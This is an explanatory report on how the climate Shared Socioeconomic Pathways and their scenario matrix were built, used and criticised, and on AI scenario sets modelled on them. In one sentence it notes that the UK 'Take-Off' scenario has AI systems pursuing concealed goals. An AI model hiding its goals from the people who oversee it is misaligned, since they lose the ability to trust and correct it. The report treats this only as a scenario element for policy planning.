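# Climate science's Shared Socioeconomic Pathways as a template for AI scenario sets

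## What are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, and how does the scenario matrix work?

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five standard accounts of how the world's societies might develop up to 2100. Each combines a short narrative with projections of population, education, urbanization and income. Climate researchers pair the SSPs with standard levels of climate change to make scenarios, which are internally consistent accounts of possible futures. They use these scenarios to explore uncertainty, not to predict the future.

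Studies are easier to compare when they share assumptions about the future. Suppose one team estimates flood losses in 2080 for a rich, well-governed world, while another estimates crop losses for a poor and divided one. Nobody can meaningfully add the two figures, and if the crop losses are higher, nobody can tell whether farms are more fragile than cities or the second team simply assumed a worse world. Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2013), in *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research*, give comparability within and across disciplines as a main reason for sharing scenarios. They also intend the scenarios for the many researchers who need a population or income path as an input but don't want to build one.

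### The scenarios of 2000 and the parallel process

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, supplied such scenarios from its first report onward. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, traces four generations of them. The SSPs belong to the fourth. The third came out in 2000 in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, or SRES, a 600-page volume by 50 authors. It contained 40 scenarios, six of which were "markers", the representative versions for general use. The scenarios followed four storylines that differed along two axes, regional versus global and economic versus environmental. At the IPCC's request, none of the scenarios included new climate policy.

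Each SRES scenario tied a particular society to a particular emissions path. Researchers designing the next generation of scenarios wanted to separate the two, so that climate modellers, impact researchers and the writers of social scenarios could work at the same time. In 2006 the IPCC also handed scenario production over to the research community, though many of the same people continued the work.

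The climate half of the matrix came first. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). A Representative Concentration Pathway (RCP) is a standard path of greenhouse gas concentrations, named for its approximate forcing in 2100. RCP8.5 ends at the equivalent of 1,350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, with forcing still rising. RCP6.0 and RCP4.5 level off at 850 and 650 parts per million, and RCP2.6 ends near 450, with forcing falling. The organizers picked these four from published modelling work and did not try to reconcile the social assumptions behind them. Climate modellers didn't need them to, because climate models use emissions, concentrations and land use as inputs, and not social conditions such as the quality of a country's schools.

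### Two kinds of difficulty

The social half took longer. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2013) set out the concept in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, a companion paper to van Vuuren's with the same main title. Their central decision was to start from the outcomes that climate researchers want to study and work backwards to the sort of society that would produce them. Scenario writers often work in the other direction, picking two large driving forces and asking where they lead, as the SRES authors did. O'Neill and colleagues chose two outcomes as axes: how hard it is for a society to cut its emissions (mitigation) and how hard it is for that society to live with a changed climate (adaptation).

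Challenges to mitigation have two sources. A society may have high emissions to begin with, because of a growing population, energy-intensive industry or cheap coal. It may also lack the technology, money, working institutions or political will to reduce them. These challenges do not include the stringency of the target, which the forcing level covers separately.

Challenges to adaptation are the social and environmental conditions that raise the risk from any given change in climate. A population crowded along a coast is highly exposed to sea-level rise, and poorly built housing suffers more damage from the same storm surge. By contrast, a good public health service reduces the harm from a heat wave. The definition again excludes the amount of climate change itself.

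Four SSPs occupy the corners of this space and one sits in the middle.

| Pathway | Name | Challenges to mitigation | Challenges to adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainability | Low | Low |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | Moderate | Moderate |
| SSP3 | Regional rivalry | High | High |
| SSP4 | Inequality | Low | High |
| SSP5 | Fossil-fueled development | High | Low |

*The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) contains the narratives for these positions. In SSP1, the world turns gradually toward sustainability. Spending on schools and health slows population growth, inequality falls, and people in rich countries come to care less about economic growth for its own sake. In SSP3, nationalism revives, countries put up trade barriers and concentrate on securing their own energy and food supplies, and investment in education and technology declines. SSP2 follows the typical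 patterns of the past century, with uneven progress and no great breakthroughs.

In SSP4, cutting emissions is relatively easy but adapting to climate change is hard, while in SSP5 the reverse is true. SSP4 describes a world in which an internationally connected elite holds most of the money, expertise and power. This elite could cut emissions fairly quickly if it chose to, because the clean technology exists and few people need to agree. The large poor population outside it would have little protection against drought or flood. In SSP5, fast growth on abundant fossil fuels pays for health, education and heavily engineered infrastructure, so most people can cope with a changing climate, but the energy system is very hard to clean up. Four of the five SSPs closely resemble SRES scenarios. SSP4 does not, and the paper describing it devotes more space than usual to defending its assumptions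 from the literature on inequality.

The group wrote the pathways using expert judgement and repeated revision. They listed the features of society that seemed to matter most for the two challenges, combined them into a story, and revised the story if it did not land in the intended corner. They posted drafts for comment and received 38 pages from 18 reviewers. There is no accepted theory of how fertility will change in countries where it is already low, so the group set it largely to suit each pathway. In SSP3, low fertility and low migration give the industrialized countries a very old population, which could make some climate impacts harder to handle. This detail carries little weight as demography because it was included to help place SSP3 in its corner.

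SSP2 is an explicit middle case, but O'Neill and colleagues deny that it is more likely than the other pathways. They point out that actual emissions had often been close to the top of earlier ranges. Most guides to scenario design recommend an even number of scenarios, so that nobody can treat the middle one as the forecast. O'Neill and colleagues included a middle case because users of earlier sets had picked a favourite anyway. They also admit that each corner could fit other stories, such as a version of SSP1 with much lower consumption and growth. A real society might also move from one corner to another. For example, a surprise breakthrough in clean technology could move an SSP3 world into SSP4's corner.

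### From a narrative to numbers

A story about regional rivalry has to be converted into inputs that a computer model can use. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their Energy, Land Use, and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2016) describes the steps.

First, groups of five to ten experts turned each narrative into input tables so that every modelling team would interpret it in roughly the same way. The entries were still in words, such as rapid or slow technological change.

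Demographers then projected each country's population by age, sex and level of education, using assumptions about births, deaths, migration and schooling that fit the narrative. Education has a large effect on these projections because women with more schooling tend to have fewer children. In a further projection, the urban share of the population reaches 60 percent by 2100 in SSP3, 80 percent in SSP2 and 92 percent in the other three pathways.

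Three teams of economists projected gross domestic product (GDP), coordinating with the demographers to keep assumptions about schooling and ageing consistent. The teams emphasized different sources of growth and got different results. Riahi and colleagues adopted as standard the projections from the team led by Rob Dellink of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

The results differ widely between SSP3 and SSP5. In 2100, the SSP3 world has 12.6 billion people with an average income of around $20,000 a year, while the SSP5 world has about 7 billion people with an average income of almost $140,000. (Both incomes are in 2005 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.) Average income is about seven times as high in SSP5, but the world economy is only about four times as large because there are fewer people.

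Modelling teams then fed the population and GDP projections into integrated assessment models, which link systems such as the economy, energy supply, land use and emissions, and turn assumptions about society into numerical paths for all of them. The teams used six models, though not every model ran every SSP. They first ran the SSPs without new climate policy, producing 24 reference scenarios in total, and then added policies to reach lower levels of forcing, producing 81 more. A simple climate model converted the emissions into concentrations and forcing.

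The reference scenarios differ widely. Energy demand more than triples over the century in SSP5 but peaks around 2060 in SSP1. Annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 range from about 25 billion tonnes to more than 120 billion.

Few researchers can use 105 scenarios, so for each SSP the group chose one model's version as the marker. The markers for SSP1 through SSP5 come from models in the Netherlands, Austria, Japan, the United States and Germany, respectively. The group considered how well each model could represent the distinctive features of the story and whether the five markers made a coherent set. A marker is not the average or median of the versions, and Riahi and colleagues recommend using as many of the others as possible. This is good advice because anyone who compares the SSP1 marker with the SSP5 marker is comparing two models as well as two societies, and cannot separate the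 effects without further runs.

### Why the SSPs leave out climate policy and climate damage

An SSP leaves out new climate policies and the effects of future climate change. The SSP5 reference scenario reaches a forcing of about 8.5 W/m², yet its very high incomes are not reduced by losses from heat, storms or failed harvests. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that an SSP may therefore not be a plausible description of the future, but they regard the omission as part of the design.

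The SSPs leave out climate policies and the effects of further warming so that researchers can measure both against a baseline. A reference scenario is a scenario without the policies under study, and the effect of a policy is the difference between a run with it and a run without it. If SSP1 already included a carbon tax, a study of carbon taxes would have no baseline. Similarly, if the modellers had already lowered SSP3's income to allow for drought, a researcher who used that income to estimate the cost of drought would count part of it twice. The same rule applies to nature, so an SSP may describe forests lost to farming but not forests lost to further warming.

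The boundary is not always sharp. Policies are classified by their main intention, so plans to improve energy security or clean up city air belong in the SSPs even though they can also lower emissions. The reference scenarios also include climate policies that were already in force when the modellers did their work.

### The matrix

Because an SSP leaves out climate policy and climate damage, it is not tied to any particular climate. The SSPs can therefore be the columns of a grid, called the scenario matrix, whose rows are forcing levels. Each cell combines one SSP with one forcing level. SSP2-4.5, for example, is the middle-of-the-road society with enough climate policy to hold forcing to about 4.5 W/m² in 2100. Used strictly, as the framework's designers do, "pathway" means a single row or column and "scenario" means a filled cell. The first full version used the forcing levels of the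 RCPs plus an extra one at 3.4 W/m². According to *Scenarios*, the grid later grew to seven levels, and climate modellers simulated eight of its cells ahead of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report.

The scenario matrix only works if quite different societies can end up at the same forcing level. If population and income determined the climate outcome, each social scenario would lead to just one forcing level, and most of the grid would be empty. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence against this. The SRES found several social scenarios for each forcing level, and a later review of published climate policy scenarios found very little correlation between forcing and assumptions about population or economic growth.

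Shared policy assumptions are standard descriptions of the climate policies that bring a society from its reference emissions down to the chosen row of the matrix. The cost of that reduction depends on how governments go about it. The assumptions specify when countries join a common effort and how well policy covers emissions from land. In SSP1 and SSP4, the whole world cooperates from 2020. In SSP2 and SSP5, regions move toward global cooperation between 2020 and 2040. In SSP3, richer regions join between 2020 and 2040 and poorer ones between 2030 and 2050, and emissions from farming and forests remain largely uncontrolled.

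Riahi and colleagues chose these assumptions mainly to reinforce the difficulty that each SSP already had. This is reasonable, since a fragmented world would probably have fragmented climate policy, but it means that each column of the matrix combines a society with a style of policy.

Some cells in the matrix are empty. Only SSP5 produces enough emissions to reach 8.5 W/m², a level whose use researchers have since disputed. The SSP3 marker scenario reaches only 7.2 W/m², and the SSP1 marker about 5. None of the models could bring SSP3 down to 2.6 W/m², the level broadly in line with limiting warming to 2°C. One of the four models that ran SSP5 could not reach 2.6 W/m² either.

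Here, "infeasible" means that a model has run out of ways to cut emissions, hit a limit on how fast new technologies can spread, or reached a carbon price so high that its equations no longer have a solution. Riahi and colleagues take the SSP3 result as a sign of increased risk that such a world could not make the change. The result does not prove that the change is impossible. Because models leave out many of the political obstacles, a feasible run does not prove that it is possible either.

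The gap at the top of the matrix creates a problem for impact research. The only society that reaches the highest forcing is rich and well protected, so no cell in the original matrix combines extreme climate change with a highly vulnerable population. Riahi and colleagues suggest filling this gap with a variant of SSP3 that has faster economic growth.

### Reading along a row and down a column

The effort needed to limit forcing to 2.6 W/m² depends on the society that has to meet the target and the policy assumptions paired with that society. The effort is reported here as an average carbon price over the century, discounted at 5 percent a year, which makes the figures much lower than what emitters would pay in later decades. In the marker scenarios, this price is about $9 per tonne of carbon dioxide in SSP1, $10 in SSP2 and $25 in SSP5. SSP3 has no price because no model reached the target.

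For SSP2 alone, however, the price runs from $10 to $110 depending on the model. That spread is much wider than the gap between the SSP1 and SSP5 markers, so readers can infer little about the effect of society from the row unless the same model produced every cell in it. Several of the six models ran all five SSPs, and those runs are the ones to use for this comparison.

An impact researcher can use the same row to compare socioeconomic conditions under equal forcing. If flood losses at 2.6 W/m² are higher in SSP4 than in SSP1, the cause is mostly where people live and what they can afford. Land use and air pollution also contribute, because they affect the local climate and differ between SSPs even when global forcing does not.

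A researcher can also keep SSP2 and change the forcing. Without new policy, the SSP2 marker reaches about 6.5 W/m², which the researcher can compare with SSP2-4.5 and SSP2-2.6. All three start from the same assumptions about population, schooling and economic growth, so the fall in damage from one row to the next is the benefit of mitigation in that society. The rise in the carbon price is a measure of the cost of mitigation. Across the whole set of SSPs, the low-carbon share of the world's energy has to rise from 17 percent in 2010 to about half by 2050 for a forcing of 3.4 W/m², and to about 60 percent for 2.6.

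The column comparison is also imperfect. Strong climate policy alters the energy system and may slow or redirect growth, so the society in SSP2-2.6 is not quite the one in the SSP2 reference scenario, although van Vuuren and colleagues expect that the change will seldom be large enough to turn one SSP into another. Climate models also differ on how much warming a given forcing causes, and they differ more on rainfall in a particular region, so a study comparing harvests in SSP2-4.5 and SSP2-2.6 needs to use several climate models for the difference to mean much.

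## What did shared scenarios achieve in climate research, and where did they fail?

Researchers took up the scenario matrix quickly. *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (O'Neill, Carter and colleagues, 2020) counted 1,378 analyses from 2014 to 2019 that used or developed the SSPs. Of these, 715 combined an SSP with an RCP, as the designers had intended. More than half of the SSP studies dealt with climate impacts, adaptation or vulnerability, most often in water, agriculture or health. Many users treated the SSPs mainly as a source of ready-made numbers. Over 890 papers used the population projections and over 780 the GDP projections, while about 580 drew on the narratives and only about 60 on the education figures.

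The matrix also let researchers separate the effects of climate from those of society. In 2018, Byers and colleagues (summarized by O'Neill and colleagues) estimated how many people would face climate risks to water, energy and land. They varied warming (1.5, 2 and 3°C above pre-industrial levels) independently of social conditions. Exposure to risks across these sectors roughly doubled between 1.5 and 2°C and doubled again at 3°C. Among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure was 8 to 32 times as high in SSP3 as in SSP1.

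These two results cover different groups, so they do not show how much climate matters relative to society. SSP3 also has many more poor people than SSP1, which probably explains part of the ratio. Even so, the comparison would have been hard to make with the SRES scenarios, which paired each society with its own emissions.

Several of the evaluators had helped design the framework, and much of their evidence for its success is how widely people used it. Wide use does not guarantee comparable results. Many studies paired an SSP with a forcing level that the models had found infeasible for it, such as RCP8.5 with any SSP except SSP5. Such pairings are sometimes harmless. *Future socioeconomic conditions may have a larger impact than climate change*, a study of nutrient pollution in the Baltic Sea, combined RCP8.5 with SSP1, but only for the 2050s, before the forcing pathways diverge much.

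O'Neill and colleagues made 20 recommendations. Few studies assessed how well a society could recover from losses, and hardly any used shared policy assumptions for adaptation. The international panel on biodiversity found that the scenarios covered too little of people's relationship with nature, so it began its own set. No SSP described rich countries whose economies stop growing, and the set barely covered wars, pandemics or sudden technological change. Officials and members of the public who took part in scenario exercises often found worlds without climate policy unrealistic.

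### How the highest pathway became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the most common forcing level in the 2020 count, with 29 percent of uses. Many researchers treated it as "business as usual", the path the world would follow without new climate policy. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calls this a misinterpretation in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*. The designers of RCP8.5 meant it to represent the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature. The median of those scenarios had a forcing of about 7 W/m² and led to about 4°C of warming, compared with about 4.5°C for RCP8.5.

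The term "business as usual" was part of the problem, because it technically applies to any scenario without additional climate policy, and there are many of them. Users had already made the same mistake with an older set. According to *Scenarios*, they often used IS92a, a high-emission scenario from 1992, as their only baseline, although the experts who evaluated the set had told them to use the full range.

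By the 2020s, RCP8.5 no longer looked like a reasonable baseline. It requires a century dominated by coal, but world coal use has been roughly flat since 2013. Hausfather reviewed five years of studies that project emissions under existing policies and found a median warming of 2.7°C in 2100, with central estimates from 2.3 to 3°C. Allowing for uncertainty in both emissions and the climate's response widened the range to 1.9–3.7°C. Emissions in these studies are close to or slightly below those in SSP2-4.5.

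It is harder to say whether RCP8.5 was a bad scenario when it was designed. In the late 2000s, many researchers expected about 4°C of warming under the policies of the time, and some critics thought the standard baselines were too optimistic about clean technology. Hausfather considers it largely impossible to know how much of the improvement came from policy and cheap renewables rather than from baselines that were too high. IPCC authors are also less confident than the central estimate suggests. In a 2024 survey that Hausfather cites, 58 percent of them saw at least an even chance of reaching 3°C by 2100.

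Climate researchers have good reasons to keep a high scenario. Warming depends on the climate's response as well as on emissions. If warming causes soils and forests to release more carbon than expected, the emissions of RCP4.5 could produce the concentrations of RCP6.0. Governments could also reverse their climate policies. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) present the next set of emissions scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They call SSP5-8.5 implausible but keep a lower high-end scenario so that researchers can study tipping points, extreme weather and the limits of adaptation. These uses are legitimate as long as nobody presents the results as the expected outcome.

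### The argument over probabilities

The designers could have reduced the confusion by stating how likely each scenario was. Modellers have resisted this because they do not want people to read scenarios as predictions. Van Vuuren and colleagues add that any probability would depend on methods and judgements that the research community does not widely share. They require only that a scenario be plausible, meaning likely enough to matter for the exercise's purposes, and they set no numerical threshold.

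Welch, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, objects in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)* (2024) that when scenarios have no probabilities attached, people can claim a one-in-a-billion scenario is as interesting as one with a 50 percent chance. Welch also warns that readers will reason backwards from outcomes to causes. Someone who sees high emissions paired with a story about inequality may conclude that inequality causes high emissions.

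Welch then tests the SSPs against history. The test divides emissions into three factors: population, income per person and emissions per dollar of income. For population, Welch relies on existing forecasts. For each of the other two, the model takes the form

log *r*(t) = log *r*(t−1) + *μ* + *ε*(t),

where *r* is the factor, *μ* its average yearly change over the past few decades and *ε* a random shock. Over *T* years the trend adds up to *Tμ*, while the typical size of the accumulated shocks grows only with the square root of *T*. The trend therefore dominates in the long run, and the range of outcomes stays fairly narrow. Average income in 2100 comes out at about $75,000, with a 99 percent interval of $52,000 to $107,000. SSP3 ($21,000) and SSP4 ($38,000) fall far below that interval and SSP5 ($140,000) far above it.

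Welch concludes that all five baselines are implausible and recommends emissions equivalent to a range from RCP4.5 to RCP7.0. The designers do not seem to have published a reply, but the argument has several weaknesses:

- Welch treats SSP1-2.6 and SSP2-4.5 as baselines and finds their technological progress impossibly fast. Both scenarios include climate policy, without which SSP1 and SSP2 end at much higher forcing.
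- The population percentiles contain errors. Welch puts 7.4 billion people at the 92nd percentile of the forecast for 2100 and 12.6 billion at the 15th.
- The model assumes that the growth trend never changes, so it will reject a story like SSP3, which is about a lasting break with the trend. SSP3's income grows by about 0.9 percent a year from 2010 and SSP5's by about 3 percent. Welch cites another forecasting model whose 99 percent range for growth in rich countries is −0.6 to 4.4 percent, wide enough to include both.

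The strongest remaining objection is the one to SSP5, because Hausfather also lists overly optimistic growth among the faults of the highest pathways.

The disagreement among probabilistic models supports the designers' caution. The lower bounds of three such models differ by a factor of three, although Welch finds the models' broad agreement comforting. For total carbon dioxide emissions over the rest of the century, the lower bound is about 900 billion tonnes in Rennert and colleagues' model, 1,870 billion in Liu and Raftery's and about 2,900 billion in Welch's. Welch's bound is the highest, though it should be the lowest because it requires very low values of all three factors at once.

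The history of RCP8.5 supports the critics on a different point. When the designers gave no probabilities, users supplied their own, and many treated a scenario at the 90th percentile of published scenarios as the expected one. The designers knew roughly where RCP8.5 stood and could have put its percentile next to its name. That would have been useful to users, even though this percentile is not a probability. But users might have ignored it, as many ignored the advice about IS92a.

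### Who decides which futures get studied

A future that no team models is unlikely to reach the IPCC's readers, however probable it is. *Scenarios* describes a long dispute about which futures get modelled. Critics say that integrated assessment models represent new technology better than changes in how people live, and that modellers rarely consider futures without economic growth. The main example is technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Many models are designed to find the cheapest path and give less weight to distant costs, so their scenarios tend to postpone emission cuts and rely on removal later. Because removal appears in so many low-warming scenarios, it can seem unavoidable, although nobody has built it at the scale they assume.

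The pool of modellers is also narrow. Fujimori, Krey and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* that 937 of 1,336 scenarios in the IPCC's latest assessment came from comparison projects, in which several teams run the same experiments. Most of these projects had European Union funding, and usually only teams in the funded consortium could take part. Fujimori and colleagues acknowledge a risk of bias, since modellers' assumptions reflect their values and backgrounds.

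Fujimori and colleagues propose a platform open to any team with an integrated assessment model. A central organization would endorse proposals for comparison projects, and each project would publish its protocol for outside comment before anyone ran a model. Teams would then submit their results to a shared database. Checks would cover whether the results match historical data, whether they are feasible in the near term (for example, nobody can build many unplanned nuclear plants by next year) and whether subtotals add up. Fujimori and colleagues expect problems with funding, staffing and uneven model quality. The platform would widen the range of countries and assumptions, but it would do less to address the concerns of critics who think integrated assessment models are the wrong tool.

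### The revision

Climate modelling groups run common experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its seventh phase. ScenarioMIP, a part of CMIP, selects the emissions scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues specify seven for the new phase.

| Scenario | Course of emissions |
|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments roll back climate policy |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then net-zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
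| Medium | Policies in force in 2025 continue at the same level |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger action comes late, with net zero around 2100 |
| Low | Net zero around 2070, with warming likely to stay below 2°C |
| Very Low | As low as plausible, with warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | A larger overshoot of 1.5°C, then carbon removal on a large scale |

Expected warming in 2100 ranges from about 1.5 to almost 3.5°C. This range is narrower than before at both ends, partly because actual emissions in the 2020s have exceeded those in many of the old low scenarios.

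The new High scenario fills the gap at the top of the original matrix. Its marker builds on SSP3, so impact researchers can study a vulnerable society under the strongest warming in the set. The new scenario names no longer include an SSP, and researchers may combine the climate results with other assumptions about society. This should discourage the backward reasoning that worries Welch.

*The apocalypse machine rolls on*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, points out that total emissions in High closely resemble those of SSP3-7.0, which it considers outdated. Hausfather's review also largely rules out SSP3-7.0 unless governments reverse their policies. High describes such a reversal, so the dispute is about how plausible that is. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is neither "business as usual" nor the reference scenario for the others, and they expect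 it to be less likely than the scenarios in the middle of the range. Earlier warnings of this kind did not work. The Medium scenario may help more because it provides a current-policy case for users who want one, although its designers do not call it the most likely.

The societies behind the scenarios are under separate review in the Scenario Evolution Process, coordinated by the committee that maintains the SSPs. It runs from 2026 to 2030 and may end in a minor update or a complete redesign. Its organizers are asking whether the pathways should include shocks, whether a society should be able to switch paths in a crisis, and whether to look beyond 2100. Van Ruijven, Ebi and colleagues (2026), in *Community Scenarios beyond the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, list the main faults they want to address: artificial baselines without policy or climate damage, weak treatment of equity, and narratives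 that are hard to apply locally. They plan surveys and workshops until mid-2027 and an expert meeting that year to propose next steps. Volunteers launched the process and are still looking for funds to coordinate it.

Each generation of scenarios has taken longer to build than the last. The building periods below come from *Scenarios*, and each set's time in use is counted until the next set replaced it.

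| Set | Built | Years to build | Main period of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1988–1990 | 2 | 1990–1992 (2 years) |
| IS92 | 1991–1994, with first release in 1992 | 3 | 1992–2000 (8 years) |
| SRES | 1996–2000 | 4 | 2000–2011 (11 years) |
| RCPs | 2005–2010 | 5 | 2011 to about 2020 (9 years) |
| SSPs | 2010–2016 | 6 | 2016 to the present (10 years so far) |

When a scenario set stays in use for many years, studies can accumulate on the same assumptions, but the numbers go out of date. O'Neill and colleagues recommend keeping the narratives stable and updating the figures at least every five years. The SSP projections started from 2010, and researchers have only recently updated the population and income figures. Climate modelling adds a further delay. In CMIP's sixth phase, about five years passed between the emissions data and the final climate runs, so the first five years of the projections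 had already passed when impact researchers received the results.

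## What has been proposed or built for AI on this model?

Climate researchers are adding AI to the existing SSPs, so that incomes, energy use and emissions in the pathways reflect what AI might do to them. AI researchers could also build a similar scenario set for AI itself, but nobody appears to have published a fully worked-out proposal for a common set on the SSP model. Governments and research groups have built AI scenario sets for their own purposes, and some of these resemble parts of the climate framework.

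### Adding AI to the climate pathways

In *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* (2024), Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues call on climate researchers to include AI and other emerging technologies in the SSPs. According to the summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), where Carlsen works, they argue that AI could affect every driver in the pathways and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

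Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, found that the SSP narratives hardly mention digital technology, apart from a brief reference in SSP5. To fill the gap, they built a statistical model of digitalization, measured by a United Nations index of online public services, digital infrastructure and skills. In data from 62 countries for 2003–2020, income per person, research spending and population size explained a country's score, so they used each SSP's projections of these three variables to project scores to 2050. By then, between 5 and 45 percent of the people in these countries would live in places with relatively low digitalization, depending on the SSP, with the highest share in SSP3.

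This extension is useful for studies of energy use or public services, but it does little to answer Carlsen's concern. SSP3 comes out lowest largely because it is poor. The model projects digitalization from income, whereas Carlsen and colleagues worry about AI changing income and everything else in the pathway. The data also end in 2020, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI could break the historical pattern.

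Other researchers start from AI's effect on emissions. A 2024 comment in *Nature*, *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?*, estimated that AI computing directly produces about 0.01 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. It urged researchers to study the much larger indirect effects under different scenarios. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, a 2026 preprint, drew on consultations with experts from universities, non-profit groups and the technology sector about how AI might raise or lower emissions. It estimated ranges for these effects up to 2040 and presented a new scenario framework for them. Another 2026 preprint, *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, found that digital and AI applications in transport and buildings carry about five times the emission risk of data centres and other infrastructure.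 If that is right, a climate scenario needs to describe how people use AI as well as how much electricity it consumes.

All of this work selects the features of AI that matter for the climate. Someone studying unemployment or the misuse of AI needs other features.

### Scenario sets about AI

In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios. CFG names the SSPs as one of four sources of inspiration, alongside scenario work by the energy company Shell, the research organization RAND and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. CFG learned from the SSPs to place AI within wider patterns of governance, inequality and environmental pressure.

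CFG began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and reduced them to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. "Multilateral AI safety agreement" means a binding framework among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China.

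Nine yes-or-no questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an escalating US–China AI race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. It then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and revised them with advice from 20 outside experts. The published scenarios are the Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings.

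CFG also dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse. It considered these futures less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. This choice is defensible for a planning exercise, but it invites the backward reasoning that Welch warned about in the SSPs. A reader who always sees open models alongside large-scale misuse may conclude that one leads to the other.

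CFG also gives numbers for two measures, which it describes as illustrations of the stories. The first is the computing power used in the largest training run, which initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Growth slows over time in both. The second is the score on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research tasks. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it. It does not present its approach as a universally replicable method.

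The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is closer in purpose to a standard. The office hopes that government departments will use the set as a "shared baseline" and write more specific versions for their own policy areas. The set replaces one from 2023, which started with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, making 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative.

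The new set has six uncertainties, each with a score from 1 to 5:

- capability
- distribution and model access
- security
- adoption
- labour displacement
- global cooperation

Labour displacement used to be part of adoption, but the office separated them because the number of people using AI is distinct from AI's effect on jobs. The scores are relative to the plausible range for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

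The five narratives share three trajectories for what the most advanced AI systems can do. Slow Burn and Open Frontier follow the slowest, in which AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy follow the middle trajectory, in which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Only Take-Off follows the fastest, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

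Some narratives share a trajectory, so a department can compare different societies with similar AI, much as an impact researcher compares two SSPs at the same forcing level. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Open Frontier, where open models have nearly caught up with closed ones, scores higher for access to AI (5 against 3) and lower for security (2 against 4). The comparison is rough because several conditions differ at once, including the cause of the slowdown. In Slow Burn, developers run into limits on computing power, data and current designs, while in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

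The fastest trajectory allows no such comparison. In Take-Off, countries race each other, developers neglect safety and AI systems pursue concealed goals. No narrative combines AI this capable with strong cooperation or secure systems, so readers cannot use the set to separate the effects of high capability from those of a badly managed race. The original climate matrix had a similar gap at its highest forcing level.

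The scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can test policies against them. They are reference scenarios only for UK policy, because other governments still act. In Augmented Growth, for instance, allies agree on safety standards. The office does not say how likely each scenario is. It generally assumes that greater AI capability leads to wider adoption, although it accepts that either could increase without the other.

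### The OECD's four capability trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), concentrates on AI capability and leaves most social effects to others. The OECD presents the trajectories as a baseline for analysing future developments and their impacts. The RCPs similarly gave climate modellers a standard input without a matching description of society.

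Hobbs and colleagues score AI on nine indicators. Six concern thinking and communication: language, social skills, problem solving, creativity, checking one's own reasoning, and learning and memory. The other three cover vision, handling physical objects, and robots' ability to act on their own in natural settings. A score of 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator.

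They also estimate the length of tasks that AI can complete at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For software, they start from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

| Trajectory | Indicator scores in 2030 | Rule for task length | Software tasks | Web navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 2–3 | Stops at twice the current length | 4 hours | 4 minutes |
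| Progress slows | 2–4 | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Progress continues | 3–4 | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | 14 days |
| Progress accelerates | 4–5 | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |

Each "day" here means 24 hours of work. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is every hour in the month. Their figure for continued progress fits this reading, since eight doublings of 137 minutes make about 585 hours, or 24 such days. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than 14 weeks. The trajectory is therefore considerably more ambitious than "24 days" suggests, and more ambitious than the accompanying narrative, which describes tasks that take a person roughly a month.

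The rule for accelerating progress is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 70 months.

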